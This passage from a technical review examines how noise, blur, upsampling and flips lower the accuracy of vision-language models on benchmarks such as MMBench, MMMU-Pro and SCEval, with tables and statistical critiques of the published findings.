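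Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each question set to keep the work manageable, sampling so that every category or subject kept the same proportion of questions. That left 869 of 4,329 MMBench questions and 532 of 2,658 MMMU-Pro questions. A full run still requires about 189,000 answers per model. They fixed the random seeds so that every model received the same noisy images.

The March 2026 preprint covers 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters: five Qwen3-VL, three InternVL3.5, two Molmo2 and one Gemma 3. Two of the Qwen models reason at length before answering. The main averages cover only the other nine, which reply with a single letter. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning tests 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same main results, with losses of about 8 points under mild glass blur and 34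 points in the worst case.

The settings for Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and Gaussian blur appear in the first section. The other noises and blurs have these:

| Corruption | Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | light scale (lower is noisier) | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Speckle noise | standard deviation relative to brightness | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Motion blur | kernel length in pixels | 5 | 9 | 15 |
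| Defocus blur | radius in pixels | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Zoom blur | zoom factor | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Glass blur | standard deviation of the blur | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Saxena and colleagues ordered the settings for each corruption by visible strength, but they did not ask people to rate the pictures or answer the questions, so "low" and "high" are their own judgements. They also did not match strengths across corruptions. In ImageNet-C, the scale for shot noise is the average number of photons that a fully bright pixel receives. If it means the same here, the noise in a pixel of brightness x has a standard deviation of √(x/scale). For mid-grey, this is 0.14 at the low setting, 0.22 at the middle and 0.32 at the high one. Even "low" shot noise would then be stronger than "high" Gaussian noise, and "high" shot noise would be three times as strong.

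### How much accuracy the models lost

Most mild changes had little effect. On MMBench, the nine models and 42 graded changes make 378 combinations at each strength. At the low setting, 304 of them lowered the score by at most 1 point or raised it, and only two lowered it by more than 10. At the high setting, the loss was at most 1 point for 94 combinations and more than 10 for 38. The table shows the average loss for two families, in percentage points.

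| Change | Qwen3-VL: low | middle | high | InternVL3.5: low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
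| "Upsample" | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |

Strong JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 20 out of 100, leaves visible blocks in a picture but barely lowered these models' scores. Strong shot noise hurt some model families more than others. Gemma lost 12.9 points, about as much as InternVL, while Molmo lost 5.6, about as much as Qwen.

Faint Gaussian noise (σ = 0.02) did no harm on MMBench. The average score was 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than on clean pictures, a gain too small to mean anything. Saxena and colleagues give no averages for stronger Gaussian noise or for salt-and-pepper noise, but they list the five most harmful changes for each model at each strength. Neither noise is on any of the MMBench lists, so salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.01 lowered no model's score by more than 2.8 points. By the same reasoning, at the high settings (σ = 0.10 and p = 0.08), each noise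 lowered the score by at most about 6 points for the largest Qwen model and about 13 for the smallest InternVL.

The shot noise results give a tighter estimate of the effect of Gaussian noise. If "low" shot noise is stronger than "high" Gaussian noise (σ = 0.10) in most of a picture, then the latter should lower Qwen's score by less than 1 point and InternVL's by about 3 at most. Salt-and-pepper noise appears twice in the lists for MMMU-Pro, where it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 1.2 points at the low setting and Qwen3-VL-4B's by 2.2 points at the high setting.

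Darkening contrasts most sharply with glass blur. Saxena and colleagues report that the strongest darkening lowers accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, while the mildest glass blur lowers it by 8.1. Elsewhere they give a loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models alone, which can't be right if it refers to the same setting. Under strong darkening, those models went from a right answer to a wrong one on an average of 3.1% of questions, so their accuracy can't have fallen by more than that. The same reasoning limits the average loss across all nine models to 4.2 points, so the true average for darkening is somewhat uncertain but well below the loss from glass blur.

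Flips and colour inversion were surprisingly harmful. Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench accuracy by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded changes caused at their high setting. Inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1 points and mirroring the picture by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues call these transformations trivial, and they think the vertical flip result suggests that models have strong priors about which way up a scene should be.

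Some of the loss, however, probably comes from questions whose right answer changed. In a mirrored picture, the cup to the left of the plate is now on the right, but the answer key still lists "left", so a model that reads the picture correctly is marked wrong. Inverted colours cause the same problem for questions about colour, and upside-down writing is hard for people too. Leaving out questions about position, colour and text would show how much of the loss remains.

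Longer reasoning did not make the Qwen models more robust. On MMBench, the two reasoning models lost an average of 1.8 and 3.0 points across all 133 settings, while the models of the same sizes that answered directly lost about 1.9 and 2.5. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning models lost 2.5 and 3.8 points, and the direct ones lost almost nothing. The reasoning models' scores had more room to fall on MMMU-Pro. With clean pictures, the larger one scored 50.0% and its direct counterpart 35.2%.

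### Which differences could be chance

A score on a few hundred questions depends partly on which questions are in the sample. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is about 1.1 points for a typical MMBench score (88% on 869 questions) and about 2.1 points for a typical MMMU-Pro score (36% on 532 questions).

Losses are more precise than this, because the model answers the same questions with clean and corrupted pictures. Only the questions on which it switches between right and wrong affect the difference. If a share h goes from right to wrong and a share g from wrong to right, the loss is h − g, and its standard error is

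√((h + g − (h − g)²) / n)

At low strength on MMBench, h averages 1.8% and g averages 1.1%, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. On MMMU-Pro, h averages 2.2% and g averages 1.7%, and the standard error is 0.9 points. A mild corruption that lowers one model's score by half a point therefore can't be distinguished from one that has no effect. Qwen3-VL-8B's 1.2-point loss to salt-and-pepper noise on MMMU-Pro is also too small to distinguish from no loss.

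Chance does not explain the large effects. Mild glass blur cost all nine models at least 5.6 points on MMBench, while the standard error of its effect is only slightly above 1 point, even though it changes more answers. The gap of about 7 points between Qwen and InternVL under strong shot noise is also too large to be chance.

### When stronger corruption does less harm

If severity labels are accurate, a model should lose more accuracy at each step from low to high. Saxena and colleagues found that 30% of the pairings of a model with a graded corruption broke this order on MMBench, and 56% did on MMMU-Pro. Spearman's rank correlation between severity and accuracy loss was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, where 1 means the loss always rises with severity and 0 is the average when the two are unrelated. The researchers conclude that how severe a corruption looks is an unreliable guide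 to how difficult it is for a model, especially on MMMU-Pro.

Chance probably explains much of this. Suppose a corruption has no effect, and the three losses differ only because a few answers switch at random. Three different numbers can come in six orders, and only one of them rises at each step, so the order would be violated five times out of six. Many cases are close to this. Even at the high setting, the loss was at most 1 point in half of the 378 combinations on MMMU-Pro and a quarter of those on MMBench. If their losses were randomly ordered, these combinations alone would produce violations in about 41% of all cases on MMMU-Pro and 21% on MMBench. The calculation is rough, since some losses below 1 point are real and some are tied, but it suggests that most of the violations come from corruptions that hardly affect the model at any strength.

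The comparison between different corruptions is better supported. Mild glass blur harms models more than strong JPEG compression, and the difference is far larger than chance would explain. But the strength labels of different corruptions have no common scale, so such comparisons show only that the labels are poor predictors of harm. No one measured people's impressions, so it is unknown whether they would predict harm any better.

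### Glass blur and the order of its levels

Glass blur is the clearest case of models losing less as the corruption gets more severe. The average loss shrinks at each step for both Qwen and InternVL, and Gemma's falls from 10.7 points at the low setting to 8.2 and then 5.5. A trend this consistent is unlikely to be chance.

The way glass blur works may explain it. The ImageNet-C version blurs the picture, swaps pixels with random neighbours, and blurs again. The strength of the blur, the distance of the swaps and the number of rounds of swapping all change from level to level, but Saxena and colleagues list only the strength of the blur. If the swapping stays the same at all three of their levels, the second blur smooths the ragged edges left by the swaps much more at the high setting than at the low one. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels preserves 73% of the contrast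 in a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, while one with a standard deviation of 1.3 pixels preserves only 12%.

In that case, "low" glass blur looks the sharpest of the three but scrambles detail the most. The reversal would then come from how the levels were defined, and models would be responding sensibly to the amount of scrambling.

Swapping pixels does seem to be harmful in itself. Mild Gaussian blur has the same standard deviation as mild glass blur, 0.5, but swaps no pixels. It is not among the five most harmful mild changes for any model on MMBench, so it can have lowered scores by no more than 2.8 points, while mild glass blur lowered them by between 5.6 and 10.7. The two blurs look fairly similar to people, but swapping pixels might also lower people's accuracy when the image contains small writing, so mild glass blur may not be minor in the third sense.

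### What "upsample" probably does

The largest losses in the benchmark, up to 34 points, come from "upsample", a corruption that enlarges the picture 1.5, 3 or 6 times. Saxena and colleagues attribute the losses to artefacts of interpolation, which calculates new pixels from the old ones around them. This explanation is hard to believe, because an enlarged picture still has all of its original detail.

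Their own results for "downsample" make the explanation even less plausible. At the high setting, downsampling shrinks the picture to 15% of its width and height, which does destroy detail, yet the four families lost only 5 to 10 points on average. Individual models lost between 26 and 34 points when the picture was enlarged six times.

Gemma 3's standard software scales every picture to 896 by 896 pixels before the encoder receives it, so an enlarged copy of a photograph should reach the encoder looking almost the same as the original. Gemma still lost 32.1 points when the photographs were enlarged.

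Cropping would explain all of this. If the program enlarges the picture sixfold in width and height and then crops it to its original size, only 1/36 of the scene remains. At the middle setting 1/9 would remain, and at the low setting 44%. All nine models would then lose the same information, which fits the narrow range of their losses. The published settings give only the enlargement factor, so confirming that the program crops would require checking the released code. Until then, the 34-point loss is poor evidence that models are sensitive to resizing.

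### The patch hypothesis

Saxena and colleagues describe vision-language models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest this fragility arises because an encoder cuts a picture into square patches and, in training, learns to handle the pixel arrangements that normally occur inside them. Glass blur and elastic transformation rearrange the pixels, so a patch's features may no longer match anything the encoder has learned. Noise, compression and darkening change pixel values but leave edges and shapes in place, so the features stay usable.

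As support, they point out that spatial changes and resizing account for 38 of the 58 losses above 10 points on MMBench (65.5%). "Upsample" alone contributes 18 of the 38. Without it, spatial changes account for 20 of the remaining 40, which is still a large share for eight kinds of change out of 48. However, most of these 20 come from strong elastic transformation and strong zoom blur, neither of which is mild.

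Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Strong shot noise moves no pixels, but it harmed InternVL and Gemma more than any level of glass blur did. Glass blur also harmed ResNet-50 more than any other blur on ImageNet-C, even though ResNet-50 slides small filters across the whole image instead of cutting it into patches. Sensitivity to scrambled pixels therefore isn't specific to encoders that use patches. The reason may simply be that scrambled edges are rare in training pictures, while grain, compression and poor light are common.

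To separate these explanations, researchers could swap pixels only within patches in one set of pictures and only across patch borders in another, keeping the number and distance of swaps equal. If the patch grid matters, the two sets should produce different losses. Researchers could also shift the whole picture by half a patch, which changes the contents of every patch without scrambling any edges. VLM-RobustBench includes neither test, so its results are consistent with the patch hypothesis but do not rule out the others.

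## How much noise it takes to lower a model's accuracy

Recent vision-language models usually tolerate Gaussian noise up to about σ = 0.10, even though people can easily see the grain. Stronger noise lowers their accuracy by amounts that vary widely between models and kinds of picture. In the most detailed experiment on this, Lee and colleagues raised the noise until the pictures no longer helped the model.

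### GLM-5.3 from faint grain to σ = 1.0

GLM-5.3 is a language model that cannot process images. Lee and colleagues attached the vision encoder of Kimi K2.6, a vision-language model, to it and trained only the connector between the two. They trained it first on conversations about images, then on competition mathematics problems that the model had to read from a picture. They tested the result on MMMU-Pro, the set of university-level questions.

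| σ | Questions | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,730 | 62.9% | 64.6% | +1.7 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| 0.05 | 1,730 | 62.9% | 64.7% | +1.8 | −0.1 to +3.8 |
| 0.10 | 1,730 | 62.9% | 63.2% | +0.3 | −1.5 to +2.2 |
| 0.10 | 180 | 61.1% | 61.1% | 0.0 | −5.0 to +5.0 |
| 0.25 | 180 | 61.1% | 55.6% | −5.6 | −10.6 to −0.6 |
| 0.50 | 180 | 61.1% | 51.7% | −9.4 | −15.6 to −3.3 |
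| 1.00 | 180 | 61.1% | 41.7% | −19.4 | −26.1 to −12.8 |
| 1.00 | 1,550 | 62.7% | 41.3% | −21.4 | −24.5 to −18.4 |

To calculate the intervals, Lee and colleagues resampled their set of questions 10,000 times and recomputed the difference each time. GLM-5.3 generates its answers partly at random and answered each question once per condition, so two runs on identical pictures would also differ by a point or so. The small gains at the top of the table are therefore not evidence that noise helps. The intervals show that a loss of more than 1.5 points is unlikely at σ = 0.10.

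Stronger noise first went through a screening test on 180 questions, six from each of 30 subjects, chosen by a fixed rule that did not depend on the model's answers. A noise strength went on to the full test only if it lowered accuracy by at least 15 points and the interval for that drop excluded zero, and only σ = 1.0 qualified.

A rule like this tends to pick results exaggerated by chance, so the confirmation test left out the 180 screening questions and used the other 1,550. The loss there was 21.4 points, slightly more than in the screening. Its interval is wider than a normal 95% interval because Lee and colleagues were also confirming a result on extreme brightening and wanted 95% confidence in both together. The losses at 0.25 and 0.50 have no such confirmation. At 0.25, the true loss could be anywhere from under 1 point to over 10.

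Without any image, GLM-5.3 answered 41.9% of the questions correctly. Noise of σ = 1.0 therefore eliminated the average benefit of having the images.

A calculation for black ink on white paper shows why. At σ = 1.0, clipping raises the ink's average brightness from 0 to 0.32 and lowers the paper's from 1 to 0.68, leaving a difference of 0.37. The typical random error in a single pixel is 0.40, which is larger than this difference. At σ = 0.25, the difference is still 0.80 and the error is only 0.15. A heavy line can stand out even at σ = 1.0 because errors cancel over many pixels, but a thin line or a small label has few pixels to average.

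There is only weak evidence that the model loses no accuracy up to some threshold of noise and then starts to fail. If the loss were proportional to σ, the confirmed result at σ = 1.0 would imply losses of about 2.1 points at σ = 0.10, 5.4 at 0.25 and 10.7 at 0.50. The last two are close to what Lee and colleagues measured, and the first is only just outside the interval for σ = 0.10. They say that their results don't establish a smooth relationship between noise and accuracy.

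If faint noise is harmless, redundancy between image patches may be part of the reason. Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs*, studied a method that speeds up LLaVA, an open model, by keeping only the visual tokens its encoder weights most heavily. With mild noise of σ = 0.1, other tokens replaced 87% of the top 15, yet accuracy hardly changed. They explain that neighbouring patches often carry nearly the same content, so the replacements were as good as the originals. Accuracy fell sharply when the method kept fewer tokens or the noise reached σ = 1.0.

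### Fourteen models on noisy video frames

Other models have lost more accuracy than GLM-5.3 at moderate noise strengths. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that accept text, images and sound. Their benchmark, SCEval, has 273 multiple-choice questions from three older collections. One hundred are about social situations in videos, 96 about other video clips, and 77 about still images with sound. For a video, the model receives one frame per second, up to eight frames. Kang and colleagues added noise to the pictures and left the question, the options and the sound unchanged.

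The noise had four strengths, with σ at 15, 40, 65 and 90. These must be grey levels out of 255, since a σ of 15 on a 0 to 1 scale would make the picture unrecognizable. Converted to the 0 to 1 scale, the strengths are about 0.06, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.35. Annotators looked at every noisy version and rejected those they could no longer interpret, which was only 2.4% at the strongest setting. The scores are averages over up to three random draws of the noise.

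| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at σ ≈ 0.35 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 73.6% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.4% | 73.0% | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 67.8% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.1% | 70.3% | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 63.6% | 11.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.5% | 65.4% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6% | 70.4% | 3.3 |
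| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 71.2% | 61.4% | 9.8 |
| OmniVinci-9B | 69.1% | 54.2% | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.4% | 58.8% | 9.6 |
| OLA-7B | 66.8% | 54.6% | 12.2 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 65.5% | 49.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 64.2% | 48.8% | 15.5 |

The six proprietary models, all from Google, lost 11.6 points on average. The other eight lost 11.3, although their scores on clean images were about 11 points lower. Noise lowered scores more than any of the other six visual corruptions in the benchmark, including motion blur and defocus blur. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models were not always more robust.

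With 273 questions, differences of a few points between models mean little. If noise changes 15% of a model's answers, the standard error of its drop in accuracy is about 2 points. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus still differs clearly from the average, but the order of most of the other models could easily change with a new set of questions.

The models also tended to fail on the same questions. At least 10 of the 14 models were wrong on 17 questions with clean pictures and on 75 under the strongest noise. The multiple-choice format may have made the loss look smaller than it was. When Kang and colleagues removed the options and had people score short written answers, noise lowered scores by an average of 14.2 points, compared with 11.4 on multiple choice.

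Failures this widespread could mean that the answer was no longer visible, so Kang and colleagues had people answer the same questions. People were right 96.7% of the time with clean inputs and 87.3% of the time with the strongest noise, the most harmful visual corruption. Their 9.4-point drop was not much smaller than the models' average drop, though they answered fewer questions in the noisy condition (228 instead of 273).

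Kang and colleagues prefer a different comparison, limited to questions that people could still answer and whose original answer still held. On those questions, people lost 2.2 points and models lost 11.0. The gap of 8.8 points (interval 7.2 to 10.2) probably overstates the models' disadvantage, because a question stays in the comparison only if people judge it answerable despite the noise. That selection almost guarantees a small human loss, and no similar selection favors the models. The models are probably more sensitive to this noise than people are, but noise of σ = 0.35 isn't minor for people either.

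### How both results can hold

The two experiments have few noise strengths in common. Kang and colleagues plotted curves for all 14 models and listed exact scores at every strength for two. Those scores can be compared with GLM-5.3's. The table shows points lost, with gains as negative numbers.

| σ | GLM-5.3 on MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Flash on SCEval | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus on SCEval |
|---|---|---|---|
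| 0.05 or 0.06 | −1.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.10 | −0.3 | not tested | not tested |
| 0.16 | not tested | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.35 | not tested | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 9.4 | not tested | not tested |

At σ = 0.25, the only larger strength that both experiments used, GLM-5.3's loss of accuracy is between those of the other two models, and its interval of 0.6 to 10.6 points includes both. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from comparing GLM-5.3 at σ = 0.10 with the other models at 0.35. The strengths between 0.10 and 0.25 matter most for deciding how much visible noise a model can tolerate, and GLM-5.3 has no results in that range. *RECAP* (2026) uses noise of σ = 0.2 and describes it as clearly visible, but says that the subject of the question remains identifiable.

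Noise strength doesn't fully explain the drops in accuracy, because Gemini 3 Flash lost more at σ = 0.35 than GLM-5.3 did at σ = 0.50. Differences between the benchmarks' images may explain some of the rest. MMMU-Pro includes many diagrams and charts, whose dark lines on a light background have nearly the highest contrast possible. Many of SCEval's questions depend on how people in a video behave. A change of expression might alter the brightness of a cheek by 0.1 across some 50 pixels. Noise of σ = 0.35 shifts the average brightness of that area by about 0.05, half of the signal, and has a larger effect on a smaller face in the background, which covers fewer pixels. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has run the same model on both benchmarks at the same noise strengths.

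SCEval's models seem to depend less on the picture than GLM-5.3 does, so greater dependence doesn't seem to explain why noise lowered their accuracy more. Replacing the frames with blank ones lowered the 14 models' accuracy by an average of 12.6 points, while removing the image lowered GLM-5.3's by 21.0. Yet the strongest noise removed about nine tenths of the average benefit SCEval's models got from the frames. GLM-5.3 lost roughly a quarter of its benefit from the image at σ = 0.25 and somewhat less than half at 0.50.

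With the strongest noise, five of the 14 models scored lower on noisy frames than on blank ones, two of them by less than half a point. The clearest cases are Baichuan-Omni-1.5, which scored 49.8% with noisy frames and 55.8% with blank ones, and Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 67.8% with noisy frames and 72.0% with blank ones. Kang and colleagues say that damaged pictures misled all 14 models more than missing pictures did, but their scores for the strongest noise don't support this for the other nine.

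Robustness also varies by model family, but the best family depends on the task. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus was the most robust model on SCEval, and the Qwen models also did comparatively well under shot noise on MMBench. But in *What do your logits know?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B lost the most accuracy to Gaussian noise and Llama-3.2-11B the least. There, the models answered yes-or-no questions about images from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with simple solid shapes. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy more overall than glass blur or motion blur.

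In that test, the models increasingly switched from "Yes" to "No" as the noise grew, and their accuracy fell towards zero. Random guessing would get half of such questions right, so accuracy that low means the right answer was nearly always "Yes". A model that can't find the object in the noise may well answer "No". If half of the right answers had been "No", the same behaviour would have lowered accuracy only to about 50%. How far accuracy falls therefore depends on the answer key as well as on how well the model recognises objects in noise, and a tendency to answer "No" can make a model look either very fragile or quite robust.

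The newest models in these experiments are GLM-5.3 with its added encoder, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. None of the experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026. The newer Gemini models had mixed results, which is a reason not to assume that the latest models have solved the problem.

### Salt-and-pepper noise

Researchers have tested salt-and-pepper noise less often, and they rarely match its strength to that of the Gaussian noise they compare it with. The natural way to match them is by root-mean-square error. Over all pixels of brightness x, the mean squared error of salt-and-pepper noise is

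d² = p · [¼ + (x − ½)²]

On mid-grey, salt-and-pepper noise that replaces 4% of the pixels (p = 0.04) matches Gaussian noise of σ = 0.10, and replacing 10% (p = 0.10) matches σ = 0.16. Salt-and-pepper noise would have to replace about 37% of the pixels to match the strongest noise in SCEval, allowing for the clipping of the Gaussian noise.

These two noise levels don't produce equal error on scanned pages. On pure white, clipping lowers the root-mean-square error of Gaussian noise at σ = 0.10 to 0.07, while the error of salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.04 rises to 0.14, as it does on black. A fair comparison with σ = 0.10 on a white page would use p = 0.01.

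*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* has the fullest measurements, though the six models it covers are all far behind current ones. Its questions come from VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs. It applies five levels each of Gaussian noise and impulse noise, the category that includes salt-and-pepper noise. The table shows how many points three of the models lost.

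| Model and noise | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B, impulse | 5.6 | 7.7 | 10.3 | 14.5 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA-13B, Gaussian | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 12.1 | 17.4 |
| BLIP, impulse | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 17.6 |
| BLIP, Gaussian | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 17.1 |
| VLE, impulse | 3.2 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 24.9 |
| VLE, Gaussian | 2.1 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 17.1 | 25.8 |

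Gaussian and impulse noise aren't necessarily equally strong at the same level, so a single row can't show which is worse. Comparing models is more informative because they were all tested at the same settings. At level 5, impulse noise lowered LLaVA-13B's accuracy by about 3 points more than Gaussian noise did, but lowered VLE's by about 1 point less. The smaller LLaVA-7B shows the same 3-point difference as LLaVA-13B. If only the root-mean-square error mattered, the same type of noise should be worse for every model. LLaVA seems particularly sensitive to isolated wrong pixels, perhaps because of its encoder.

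The sixth model, PNP, lost at least 21 points at the mildest level of every corruption, including a slight change in brightness. This is probably because its clean score came from a different procedure, so its losses are not usable.

Noise can lower the accuracy of image classifiers much more. *HOLE* (2025) tests two of them on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes. One is a vision transformer, a network that cuts pictures into patches as the encoders of vision-language models do. Salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.10 lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 62.0%, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 left it above 89%. The other, ResNet-50, dropped from 89.5% to 10.0% under the salt-and-pepper noise, which is no better than guessing. The salt-and-pepper noise was stronger than the Gaussian noise, since p = 0.10 corresponds to a σ of at least 0.16. The pictures are also only 32 pixels wide,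 so a few wrong pixels can cover an animal's whole head.

Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, measured how close in meaning a model's captions were to captions written by people, on a scale where 1 means identical. They report a different model at each noise level, so their results can't show how a model's score falls as noise increases. Only BLIP-2 appears under both types of noise, scoring 0.65 on clean pictures, 0.47 under "high" Gaussian noise and 0.45 under "medium" impulse noise. This is weak evidence that impulse noise, which scatters black and white dots over the picture, is more harmful than Gaussian noise, because it comes from one model and the two noise strengths weren't matched.

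The best evidence for recent vision-language models is still the small accuracy losses that Saxena and colleagues found on MMMU-Pro. Their strongest noise setting, p = 0.08, has a root-mean-square error of 0.14 on mid-grey, well above that of their strongest Gaussian noise.

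## Blur, fine detail and what the question asks for

Blur removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes visible, so its effect on accuracy depends on whether a question is about details or shapes. Defocus blur hardly lowered scores on SCEval, where many questions are about how people in a video behave. On questions about charts, the same kind of blur can cut a model's number of right answers by more than half.

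### A letter and a dog

Suppose a photograph shows a dog 200 pixels wide next to a sign in block capitals. The letters are 12 pixels tall, with strokes 2 pixels wide and 3-pixel gaps between the horizontal strokes. In this lettering, a P is an F with one extra stroke at the upper right, 2 pixels wide and 3 pixels tall. One question asks which letter is on the sign, and another asks which animal is beside it.

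Gaussian blur is a weighted sum of pixels, so the difference between a blurred P and a blurred F is just the P's extra stroke, blurred. At its darkest point, the blurred stroke keeps 33% of its contrast when s = 1.5, 14% when s = 2.5 and 6% when s = 4. For black ink on white paper, 6% is still about 15 grey levels, enough for a program given the lettering to tell the two letters apart. If the ink is only 20 levels darker than the paper, the same 6% is about one level, which rounding or a little noise can hide.

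The same blur softens the dog's outline but leaves the brightness of its middle unchanged. Most of the change from dog to background happens in a band 2s pixels wide, which is 3 pixels at s = 1.5 and 8 pixels, or 4% of the dog's width, at s = 4. The effect depends on the width of the blur relative to the width of the detail, so it would take a blur of s = 150 to weaken the whole dog as much as s = 1.5 weakens a 2-pixel stroke. A question about the name on the dog's collar, however, would again depend on thin strokes.

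### How the blurs differ

Gaussian, defocus and motion blur all lose information, but at different stripe widths. Defocus blur over a disc of radius r multiplies the contrast of stripes with a cycle of L pixels by

2J₁(2πr/L) / (2πr/L)

where J₁ is a Bessel function, a wave that gradually dies away. The factor is zero at L = 1.64r, so stripes of that width disappear completely. Just below that width it is negative, which means that light and dark stripes swap places. Motion blur has similar zeros and reversals for stripes that lie across the direction of movement, but it doesn't affect stripes that run along it. The table uses the middle settings of VLM-RobustBench and assumes that motion blur weights all pixels along its line equally.

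| Contrast that remains | 4 pixels per cycle | 8 pixels | 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, s = 1.5 | 6% | 50% | 96% |
| Defocus, radius 3 | −12% | 45% | 96% |
| Motion, length 9, across the stripes | 11% | −11% | 88% |
| Motion, length 9, along the stripes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sideways motion can therefore wipe out the upright strokes of a small letter and spare the horizontal ones.

Zoom blur averages enlarged copies of the picture, so the smear grows with distance from the centre. In ImageNet-C's code, even the mildest zoom blur includes copies enlarged by 10%. At that setting, a sign 300 pixels from the centre smears over 30 pixels, while a dog in the middle stays fairly sharp.

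Glass blur and elastic transformation mainly rearrange an image's pixels. Elastic transformation moves neighbouring pixels together, so a letter bends but may stay readable. Glass blur moves them independently and breaks up thin strokes, which may be why its mild setting did so much harm in VLM-RobustBench. In principle, someone with a record of where each pixel went could reverse the changes. A model has no such record, so for small print the scrambling can be as harmful as losing the detail altogether.

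### The same blur on different questions

The clearest evidence that harm depends on the question comes from Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They corrupted the pictures in MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, and reported scores by type of task. These are the results for Phi-3-Vision, a small Microsoft model:

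| Task | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and other figures | 57.6% | 50.6% | 27.9% | 26.8% |
| Word problems | 31.2% | 31.2% | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| Textbook questions | 54.4% | 51.3% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| General questions about images | 36.9% | 34.6% | 33.0% | 34.6% |
| Geometry problems | 41.8% | 39.9% | 43.8% | 42.3% |

Defocus blur lowered the model's score on figures by 31 points but did not lower its score on geometry. To read a value off a chart, the model has to make out small labels and numbers, whereas a geometry diagram usually consists of a few long lines, and the question often gives the lengths and angles in words. The average over all tasks fell from 45.2% to 32.6%, which does not show this difference. Phi-3.5-Vision, a later version, showed the same pattern.

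Blur can affect some answers about a picture much more than others. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested whether models recognise the typography of printed text. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on clean images with 66.7%, lost 17.3 points under blur. Colour recognition stayed above 90% even under severe corruption, because a letter keeps most of its colour after its edges have gone. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% under all the corruptions. A model that can't use the fine detail in a clean picture loses little accuracy when blur removes it, so the difference between the two models may not be the trade-off between capability and fragility that *Reading ≠ Seeing* describes.

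Blur can harm reading well before it makes the text illegible. In *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026), 15 models read text in scenes whose surroundings suggested something else. Only the text was blurred, and the blur strength, s, depended on h, the height of the text box in pixels. Moderate blur used s = 0.03h, with a minimum of 1.2 pixels. Strokes are often about an eighth as wide as a letter is tall, so a stroke in a box 100 pixels high would be 12 or 13 pixels wide and keep about 96% of its contrast at the centre. Moderate blur still lowered the rate of literally correct readings by 13.8 points, and all 15 models relied more on the surroundings and rewrote the text more often. In the four models also tested with strong blur, the rewriting rate reached 43 to 61%.

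Small print can be hard for models to read even without blur. *Hawkeye* (2026) studied video frames in which a printed object shrinks until its text is 20 pixels tall or less. The ordinary models in its comparison tended to read the largest print and neglect the rest, and GPT-5 returned nothing for 14.5% of frames. Shrinking a page affects thin strokes much as blurring does, because both merge the strokes with the paper around them.

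A more direct test would blur one set of pictures and compare how well models answer questions about headlines, small details and layout. *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026) sorted 7,000 questions about 4,013 pictures into these three groups, but reported only combined results.

### TextVQA-C and GQA-C

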